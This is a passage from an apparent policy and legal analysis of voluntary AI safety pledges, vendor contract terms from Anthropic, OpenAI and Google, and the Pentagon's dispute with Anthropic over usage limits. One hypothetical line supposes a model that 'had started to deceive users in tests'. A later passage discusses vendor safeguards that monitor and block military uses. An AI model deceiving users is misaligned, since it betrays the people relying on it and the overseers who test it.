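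The dates are an improvement because readers can now tell when a company is late. But companies have to publish only the roadmap, which is itself a list of further goals. Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 30 and still be years from a completed audit. The controls are also unclear. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relayed a Semafor report that the companies and the government had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

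Whether a company is found to have kept its pledges depends on who judges. The companies choose their own controls and standards, and directors review the results. The external auditor could be a real check, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether it can publish its findings. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to detect but don't increase the consequences of breaking it.

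Commentators disagree mostly about whether the accord is a first step or a substitute for law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Rugaber and colleagues quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to, so, as with the 2023 pledges, a company could comply in full without having changed much.

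### The Paris Call

Six governments, including France's and Canada's, and ten companies signed a broader declaration on November 9. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to a public repository of evaluation methods and results. The signers also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

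The promise to publish findings would do more for customers than anything in the White House accord, because it would let them compare vendors. The declaration's signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment adds little where a standard is already law, and it has no effect where no authority has adopted one. The declaration sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Even the promise to publish would be difficult to enforce, because each company can decide which findings are sensitive.

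### Voluntary programs in other industries

The AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. Researchers have had much longer to study Responsible Care, a program that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the program had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

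*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced its members' toxic emissions. It used the US government's inventory of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those of similar plants. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the program's reputation.

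That second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because companies that join a program may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with similar plants outside the program. The result supports King and Lenox, although it depends on how well the statistical correction worked.

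Penalties seem to affect which companies join voluntary industry programs. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four such programs in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*. The forestry association's program, which expelled companies that did not comply, attracted cleaner companies, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care program attracted dirtier ones. With only four programs, other differences between the industries could explain this result.

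Voluntary programs don't always fail, though researchers sometimes disagree about whether a particular one worked. In the 33/50 program of the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the program led participants to cut their releases, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded that the reductions largely continued an earlier trend. The program at least had numerical goals and a measure that everyone accepted.

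Federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers. Nobody collects comparable figures on how often AI companies' safeguards fail. Until someone does, studies of AI pledges will mostly measure paperwork, and a poor result like the one for Responsible Care could go unnoticed for years.

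In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to classify what companies write about climate risk, and applied it to companies that had publicly endorsed a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk and that the companies reported mainly on the less important topics.

*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), a later study by the same researchers, examined more than 14,000 annual reports by large companies from 2010 to 2020. The researchers calculated the share of each report's climate commitments that were not specific, such as "we are committed to reducing our footprint" rather than a promise of a 30 percent cut by a stated year. Companies with vaguer commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions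 and more negative news coverage. Of the initiatives examined, only one, in which investors pressed particular companies directly, was associated with less vague commitments.

These are correlations, and a company that expects its emissions to rise has an obvious reason to avoid promising a number. Vague wording is a warning sign whether it leads to higher emissions or results from expecting them. Nobody has published a similar study of AI safety frameworks with an independent measure of harm, so it is not known whether the pattern holds for AI companies.

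## What AI vendor contracts say about safety

AI vendors make more exact promises in customer contracts than in public pledges, and customers can enforce the contractual ones. But most of these concern data and information security, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its standard terms that its models will behave safely. Large customers can negotiate, so a bank or a government agency may have better terms than the published ones.

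### Standard terms from Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the two companies' standard terms for businesses, including their data processing addenda. The OpenAI column draws on its updated addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, and on the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which a newer version replaced on the same date. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes passages from the newer version on indirect damages, refunds and service reductions, and these match the old wording. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs in certain lawsuits.

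| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Only that it has authority to sign; the service comes "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Checking outputs | The customer's job | The customer's job |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |
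| Incident notice | Within 48 hours, for breaches of personal data | "Without undue delay", for breaches of personal data |
| Notice of product changes | None | If an update materially reduces functionality |
| Audits | Reports on request; customers may audit data controls at their own expense | Reports once a year on request; customers may audit data processing at their own expense where the law requires it |
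| Changes to the terms | 30 days after posting | 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the change material; otherwise on posting |
| Safety framework included | No | No |

OpenAI's warranty gives a customer more grounds for a claim than Anthropic's, because OpenAI defines documentation as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A customer could argue that this includes system cards, and that OpenAI breaches the warranty if a model behaves much worse than its card describes. OpenAI could reply that a system card reports past tests of a model and does not describe the service.

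Anthropic's terms require each party to comply with all laws that apply to its side of the arrangement, which for Anthropic means providing the service. If a law requires Anthropic to follow a safety framework, a customer could argue that ignoring the framework also breaches the contract. Anthropic might answer that such a law governs how it develops models, not how it provides the service. A customer that won this argument would still have to prove a loss.

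Two rules of interpretation in Anthropic's terms make vague wording riskier for customers. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but these terms treat neither party as the drafter. Headings also don't affect what a clause means. The heading of the inspection clause helped Wal-Mart in court, but neither side could use a heading that way under Anthropic's terms.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

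Both vendors will defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but neither offers a similar indemnity for claims that a model gave dangerous advice or damaged someone's files.

The customer's own indemnity is wider. Under Anthropic's terms, it covers lawsuits over the customer's inputs and violations of the usage policy, and the cap on damages does not apply to it. A company that pays Anthropic $200,000 a year could owe the full $3 million if an employee misuses Claude and the victim sues Anthropic for that amount. If Claude makes an error that costs the company $3 million in lost contracts, the company probably recovers nothing, because Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate and excludes lost contracts from damages.

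OpenAI is somewhat more generous about security. Its exclusion of lost profits and other indirect losses does not apply if it fails to follow its published security measures or breaches confidentiality, but the liability cap still does. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $1.5 million in profit through such a security failure could claim the lost profit but collect no more than $200,000, unless it proved gross negligence or willful misconduct.

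### What counts as an incident or a change

Anthropic has to report an incident only if a breach of its own security destroys, alters or exposes the customer's personal data. If no customer's personal data was involved, it would not have to report that someone had stolen a model's weights, that its filters for weapons advice had failed for a week, or that a model had started to deceive users in tests. It probably would not have to report that an AI agent had deleted a customer's records using access the customer gave it, because nobody would have breached Anthropic's security.

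OpenAI's addendum has a similar trigger but no fixed number of hours. It does cover breaches at subcontractors and other third parties that process the data for OpenAI.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms require the company to announce that a model has become less safe. OpenAI must notify customers of an update that materially reduces the service's functionality, and the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave. If an update made a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, OpenAI could argue that it had not reduced functionality. Anthropic's commercial terms do not require it to notify customers of model changes, although customers can end the contract at any time.

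The two companies also differ on changes to their security measures. Anthropic may update its measures only if they do not materially reduce the service's overall security after the change. OpenAI may weaken its measures, and the customer can then terminate. However, the customer has to act within five business days of the update, and the clause does not require OpenAI to announce it. A customer that checks the security page once a month would usually miss the deadline.

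### What the audits cover

Anthropic's security schedule contains some of the most precise promises in its contract. Staff passwords must have at least 16 characters, stored data must be encrypted at a stated strength, and outside specialists must try to break into the systems every year. A customer can ask for a summary of the latest break-in test and for the auditors' annual reports. These documents let a customer check the vendor's information security without doing its own audit, but they aren't designed to show whether users can get a model to give dangerous advice.

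A customer that conducts its own audit of Anthropic normally pays Anthropic's reasonable costs as well as its own. Anthropic pays its own costs if data protection law requires the audit or the audit follows a security breach. The customer may use the results only to meet its regulators' audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum, so it could not publish them to warn other buyers. OpenAI treats audit results as its confidential information. Where the law allows, it may provide a summary of its existing reports instead of allowing an audit.

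In the same addendum, Anthropic's customers agree that the listed security measures are appropriate to the risk. A customer that later called those measures inadequate would contradict its own contract. It would have a stronger case if Anthropic had failed to carry out one of them.

### Which document prevails

A vendor's terms consist of several documents, and a higher-ranking document can override a safety promise in a lower-ranking one. At OpenAI, the order form ranks first, followed by the service-specific terms, the main agreement and the general policies. The order form is therefore the safest place for a negotiated safety clause. Updates to the agreement also do not apply to order forms that both parties had already signed, except for changes the law requires and terms for newly launched services. Customers who ordered through an automated web page do not get this protection.

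Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override its commercial terms for the services they cover. One section concerns "Covered Models", a category Anthropic can assign any model to. Customers who use these models agree that Anthropic may keep their inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if Anthropic had promised them zero data retention.

This safety measure lets Anthropic review the data but does not require it to. If Anthropic failed to notice that criminals were using a covered model, other customers could not claim that it had broken this clause.

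Similarly, OpenAI may suspend a customer's access under its May 2025 agreement to stop a "Security Emergency", defined as use by the customer or its users that could create a security risk or a credible risk of harm. The definition does not cover a model that behaves dangerously without any such use.

Vendors have started to assign responsibility for AI agents in the same way. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's 2026 service terms require people who deploy its autonomous agents to give them clear instructions, set limits and monitor what they do, and make those users liable for the agents' transactions. Some of this is reasonable, because only the user knows which purchases an agent should make. But a user who sets sensible limits can still be harmed by a fault in the model, which only the vendor can fix.

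### Google's terms and preview products

Google makes a stronger promise about product changes than Anthropic or OpenAI. It must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a cloud service or a material part of one, according to ConductAtlas's machine-generated summary of Google's October 2026 terms. A customer can easily check whether it received the notice. The promise may not cover replacing one model version with another inside the same service. Google otherwise disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows.

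Google Cloud also restricts testing. A customer may run its own benchmark tests on the services but may not let a third party do so. It may publish the results only if it includes enough information for others to repeat the tests and lets Google test the customer's own public products in return. The clause does not define a benchmark test, so a hospital that wants to hire an outside laboratory to measure how often a model gives unsafe medical advice should get Google's permission first.

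Customers have even less protection when they use preview or beta products, a category that often includes the newest models and features.

- Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less.
- Google limits its liability for previews to $25,000 or the contract's normal cap, whichever is less. Its data processing terms generally do not apply, and it can change or withdraw the product without notice.
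- OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under its May 2025 agreement and warns that they have not been through the same security measures and audits as its other services.

If a customer paying Anthropic $200,000 a year switched from a standard service to a beta one, the maximum it could claim would fall by 99.5 percent. The vendor decides which label to use. Google's labels include "Experimental", which it used for the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Buyers should therefore check a product's release status as well as the contract.

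Customers also have to keep up with changes to contract terms. Google Cloud logged four sets of changes to its service terms between May 4 and July 16, 2026. Most concerned individual products, but one clarified that using a preview model inside a finished service does not cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service.

### Clauses written by public buyers

Governments buy enough software to propose their own terms. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can use, published draft AI clause 552.239-7001. It would have given the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose".

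That license would have limited the vendor's usage policy. For example, an agency could have used the model for kinds of surveillance that the vendor bans but the law permits. The Pentagon has sought similar wording in its contracts with AI companies. People who think the law should set the limits will see this as proper democratic control, since a private company would otherwise decide what an elected government may do. The objection is that law often changes more slowly than AI, and the vendor may know of dangers that legislators have not considered.

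In June 2026 the GSA followed with a narrower draft, which was still a proposal. It would set duties for handling government data, give a vendor in breach notice and a chance to fix the problem, and allow termination for cause if the vendor does not fix it. Because these are contract duties with a stated consequence, the draft does better on the eight questions than most vendors' safety terms do.

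Giving a vendor time to fix a breach works better for some duties than for others. A vendor that has not delivered a report can deliver it late with little harm to the agency. But if the vendor has trained a model on government data, deleting its copy of the data does not remove the data's effect on the model, and retraining the model could cost millions of dollars.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement cover how a system works in more detail. Procurement experts drafted them with the European Commission's support, and public bodies can choose whether to use them. The March 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a light version for other systems.

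The full version requires the supplier to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, supply technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the public body explain individual decisions. The light version covers similar subjects with fewer, more adaptable requirements.

How strict these clauses are depends partly on the buyer. The parties describe the system's purpose, its required accuracy and other details in annexes. If an annex requires a benefits system to identify eligible applicants correctly in 97 percent of a set of test cases, the buyer can run the cases and count the errors. If it requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the parties still have to agree on what that means. The clauses set detailed duties but leave liability and payment to the main contract. If that contract has a low cap on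 damages, the buyer can recover little in damages when the vendor breaches those duties.

A US coalition of public agencies led by the city of San José, California, publishes a fact sheet for AI vendors to complete, covering matters such as a system's training data and performance. Recent proposals for US states would make vendor fact sheets mandatory. A fact sheet helps buyers compare products before signing, but it mostly contains representations about a system on one date. Buyers would need a separate clause requiring vendors to update the fact sheet whenever they change the model.

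### What customers can check and what it costs vendors

The clauses that customers can check most easily often place little burden on vendors, but there are exceptions. The table covers terms written by vendors and by buyers, and its estimates of the burden are rough judgments.

| Clause | Can the customer check it? | Main cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit reports on request (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Yes | Small, because the vendor already commissions the reports |
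| Notice of a data breach within 48 hours (Anthropic) | Partly; the vendor knows when it became aware | Small until a breach, when staff must report before they know all the facts |
| Service matches its documentation (OpenAI) | Partly; the parties may disagree about what is material | Moderate; careless documentation becomes a liability |
| 12 months' notice before ending a service (Google) | Yes | Potentially large, because the vendor has to keep an old service running |
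| No training on the customer's data (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Hardly at all | The value of the data, plus the cost of keeping it separate |
| License for any lawful purpose (GSA, March draft) | Yes; the agency sees whether the vendor blocks a use | Loss of control over uses the vendor considers dangerous |
| Technical documentation and logs (EU model clauses) | Mostly, though the buyer may not notice omissions | Large for complex systems, and some details may be trade secrets |
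| Completed fact sheet (state proposals) | Partly; the buyer can test some answers | Small to complete, larger if a false answer leads to a claim |

Almost any established vendor can supply a security audit report, so agreeing to supply one is weak evidence of safety. A vendor gives up more when it agrees to keep an old model available for a year while a customer tests the replacement.

### Why promises get lost in the supply chain

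Many organizations never sign a contract with the company that makes the model they use. A hospital might buy note-taking software from a small firm, which pays a model provider for each request. The hospital can negotiate with the software firm, but the software firm usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

Restrictions on use pass easily from the AI provider through software firms to the hospital. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the software firm's customers to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms, so those customers accept future changes to a contract they may never have read. IPsoft, another software vendor, refers customers of its AI features to the policies of the model providers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The providers can insist on this because they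 can suspend a software firm whose users break the rules.

Promises to the hospital have no such backing. Suppose the hospital wants to be told within 24 hours about any serious safety fault in the model. The provider has promised to notify the software firm only of personal data breaches, so the firm may not learn of the fault. The firm can refuse the hospital's request, promise notice within 24 hours of learning of a fault, which gives the hospital little protection, or promise to report every fault and hope that the provider tells it in time.

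That last choice can ruin the software firm. If it has 20 hospital customers and owes each $100,000 for failing to report a fault, it owes $2 million. If it pays the provider $300,000 a year and their contract caps the provider's liability at 12 months' fees, it can recover at most $300,000, and only if the provider broke a promise of its own. The software firm would have to cover the other $1.7 million or more. A careful firm will therefore offer its customers little beyond what its provider has promised.

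Even promises that the software firm passes on to the hospital become weaker. If the provider and the software firm each have 48 hours to report a data breach after becoming aware of it, the hospital could hear about it four days after the provider did without either company being late. The hospital also usually can't sue the provider under the provider's contract with the software firm. For example, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement explicitly rules out rights for third parties.

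Data protection is the main exception, because the law requires companies to pass these duties on. Anthropic must hold its subcontractors to data protection obligations substantially as protective as its own, and it remains liable for what they do, up to the contract's cap. OpenAI makes a similar commitment. *Addendum Claude*, the German software company BRYTER's draft terms for customers who use Claude through its product, also supplements a data processing agreement. The standard contracts don't require companies to pass on similar duties to test models or report dangerous behavior.

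Buying through a large cloud company may not solve the problem. Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's cloud are a direct agreement with the customer (Anthropic, 2024), so these customers have a contract with each company. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. In an older version of Google's terms, reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google disclaimed all liability for customers' use of other companies' models. If a fault arose where the two systems meet, each company could blame the other, and the customer would have to find out which was responsible.

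Google Cloud customers who buy through an independent reseller can get service credits and refunds only from the reseller. Google's data processing addendum does not cover customer data held in the reseller's part of the system. For that data, Google follows its separate agreement with the reseller. Customers are responsible for finding out whose part of the system holds their data.

Large buyers can sometimes get model providers to change their terms. In an earlier agreement for US government customers, OpenAI accepted that material updates to its policies would not apply unless the customer agreed to them, for example by using a new service. The GSA's March draft instead addressed the supply-chain problem by making the contractor responsible for its AI providers' compliance. That gives the agency someone to hold liable, but it helps only if the contractor can get matching promises from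 the provider or can afford the risk. A small reseller may be unable to do either and might have to stop bidding for the work.

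## The Pentagon disputes over contract limits on use

A vendor's usage policy binds its customers, and most customers accept it. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. It blacklisted Anthropic when the company refused.

In these disputes the vendor was trying to bind the buyer, whereas a hospital or bank that negotiates a safety clause is trying to bind the vendor. The lessons about who can check a limit and who decides what it means apply in both cases. The blacklisting is less relevant to hospital and bank contracts, because no commercial vendor can declare a customer a national security risk.

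### Anthropic's refusal

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which also used Claude through contractors, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

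Anthropic could not technically enforce those two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model or switch it off after deployment. It had to rely on the Pentagon to comply, much as a customer has to rely on a vendor's promise not to train on its data.

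In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions for a new deployment. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general rule by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that officials had 180 days to do so.

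Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits, which would be awkward in the middle of an operation.

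On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label no US company had received before, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract language: "I think we are very close here."

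### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. After criticism from the public and its own employees, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance on March 2.

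The contract's main term lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", so a use breaches it only if it is illegal. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and they may do so in secret. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data from commercial brokers, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. If OpenAI objected to a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, it would have to show that the Pentagon had misread the law, possibly without seeing the Pentagon's argument.

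It is also unclear which version of the law applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as dated January 25, 2023. But the main permission refers only to "applicable law", with no date. A national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was very skeptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

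OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon wrote the directive, interprets it and can replace it. OpenAI could prove a breach by showing that the Pentagon had ignored a clear requirement for human control, but showing only that a weapon had fired without human approval would not be enough.

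The March wording on surveillance begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which lawyers could read in two ways. The phrase might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, so lawful surveillance would never be a breach. Or it might only state that the ban agrees with the law. Tillipman favors a reading close to the first, in which the phrase refers to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI could argue for the second reading from the amendment's next sentence, which records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon regards buying such data as lawful, so that sentence would have little effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance.

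The system also "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. A breach therefore depends on the user's intent, which OpenAI would find hard to prove. Laperruque describes how US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. An analyst who asked a model to find foreign suspects in that data would also be searching those Americans' records, but without intending to monitor them, and so might not breach the contract. Asking the model to track a named American in the same data would be a much clearer breach.

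The parties could also disagree about what "surveillance" means. The government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. The amendment partly closes this gap by mentioning the "use" of commercially acquired data, but it does not mention searches of intercepted messages. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or setting procedures for handling them.

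Buyers should watch for "intentionally" in a vendor's promises too. If a vendor agrees not to intentionally train its models on customer data, an engineer could add the data to a training set by mistake without breaching the contract.

OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI could check this more easily than a restriction based on purpose, because it would only need to know which agency was using the system. But the contract language OpenAI published does not include the restriction, and Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run its requests.

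### Technical controls

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording to enforce its limits. It runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI argues that these measures make its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's.

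| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's limits, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit depend on what the law allows? | No | Largely, though OpenAI says the law is fixed at signing |
| Can the vendor see how the Pentagon uses the model? | No | Yes, through its own monitoring |
| Can the vendor block a forbidden use? | Only by training the model in advance to refuse | Yes, through safeguards it can update |

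Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens. Her main question is what happens when the stack blocks a lawful use. The contract permits all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards, and the published excerpts do not settle which prevails. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would put lawful use first.

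According to Tillipman, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped the models would be good enough that the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He did not sound as though he had a firm contractual right. The protection he described depends on OpenAI's bargaining power, which could shrink if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer safeguards.

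The other two measures are weaker. Keeping a model in the cloud prevents its use in weapons that must operate without a connection, but Astral Codex Ten notes that such a model could still steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. The lawyer consulted for the post also doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

Filters also work poorly for a ban that depends on the user's intention. A request to list every phone that visited three addresses looks the same whether the analyst is hunting a foreign spy or monitoring a protest. OpenAI could block all such requests, including lawful ones, or allow them and rely on the analyst's honesty. Technical controls work best for limits based on facts that software can detect, such as which agency is logged in or which database it is searching.

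### Contract types and remedies

If the Pentagon broke one of these limits, the vendor's remedy would depend on the type of contract. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook. Under these contracts, the Contract Disputes Act usually requires the contractor to keep working while it pursues a claim, and the remedy is usually money.

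Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "Other Transaction", a more flexible type of contract that falls outside the rulebook and the act. The parties to such an agreement have only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies they negotiated. OpenAI has not said which type of contract it signed, so Tillipman considers it impossible to assess whether OpenAI's red lines are enforceable in practice.

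If the Pentagon gets a model through a contractor such as Palantir and misuses it, the model's developer may have a claim only against the contractor, not against the Pentagon.

Suppose the Pentagon used a model in March for surveillance that the contract forbade, and the vendor found out in June. Under a standard federal contract, the vendor could file a claim, keep supplying the model and perhaps win an award a year or two later. The award would probably be small, because the vendor would have lost little money. Most of the harm would fall on the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract.

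OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Termination would prevent further misuse but could not undo the surveillance from March to June. It would also end every legitimate use of the model, so a vendor might hesitate to terminate over a single violation. In wartime, a vendor may not be able to terminate at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

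A commercial buyer has the same timing problem. If a vendor's update makes a medical chatbot dangerous, the right to end the contract doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice. A right to test the update first, or to stay on the old version, could prevent the harm.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The other, from 2018, has a similar definition but also covers those who "otherwise manipulate" a product.

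On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In a four-page risk memo, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government had also given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

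Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not a vendor's open insistence on contract terms. She also found procedural errors, including the Pentagon's failure to explain why less drastic measures would not work. She struck down the designation under that law and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another vendor.

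The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the 2018 law on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" and "deny" as requiring no bad motive. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from the technology trade association CCIA.

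The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). It rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

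Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Lin also stressed that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is deployed to shut it down, while the majority stressed that Anthropic can train Claude beforehand to refuse certain tasks. Both points can be true, but the majority's reasoning creates a problem for any vendor that enforces its contract limits with technical controls, because those controls also let the vendor block a military task. OpenAI's safety stack could arguably meet the same definition if it blocked a lawful use.

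On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies.

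### When the other party has more power

The dispute was mainly about whether new contracts would keep Anthropic's limits, not whether the Pentagon had breached the old contracts. Better drafting or a stronger remedy for breach would therefore have done little to help Anthropic, because a limit lasts only as long as its contract, and a party with enough power can demand that the next contract omit it.

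Refusing can also cost a vendor far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its July 2025 agreement. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon could turn to vendors that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, which is one reason Tillipman and Laperruque both want public lawmaking rather than private negotiation to decide how the military may use AI.

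Most buyers of AI have less bargaining power than the vendor, just as Anthropic had less than the Pentagon. A hospital may win a good safety clause this year, but the vendor may refuse to renew it. The hospital is better protected if it can move to another vendor or if it controls the safeguard itself. For example, a hospital that removes patients' names before sending their records to a model depends less on the vendor's promise to keep those names private.

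## When a law or regulator can enforce a public safety statement

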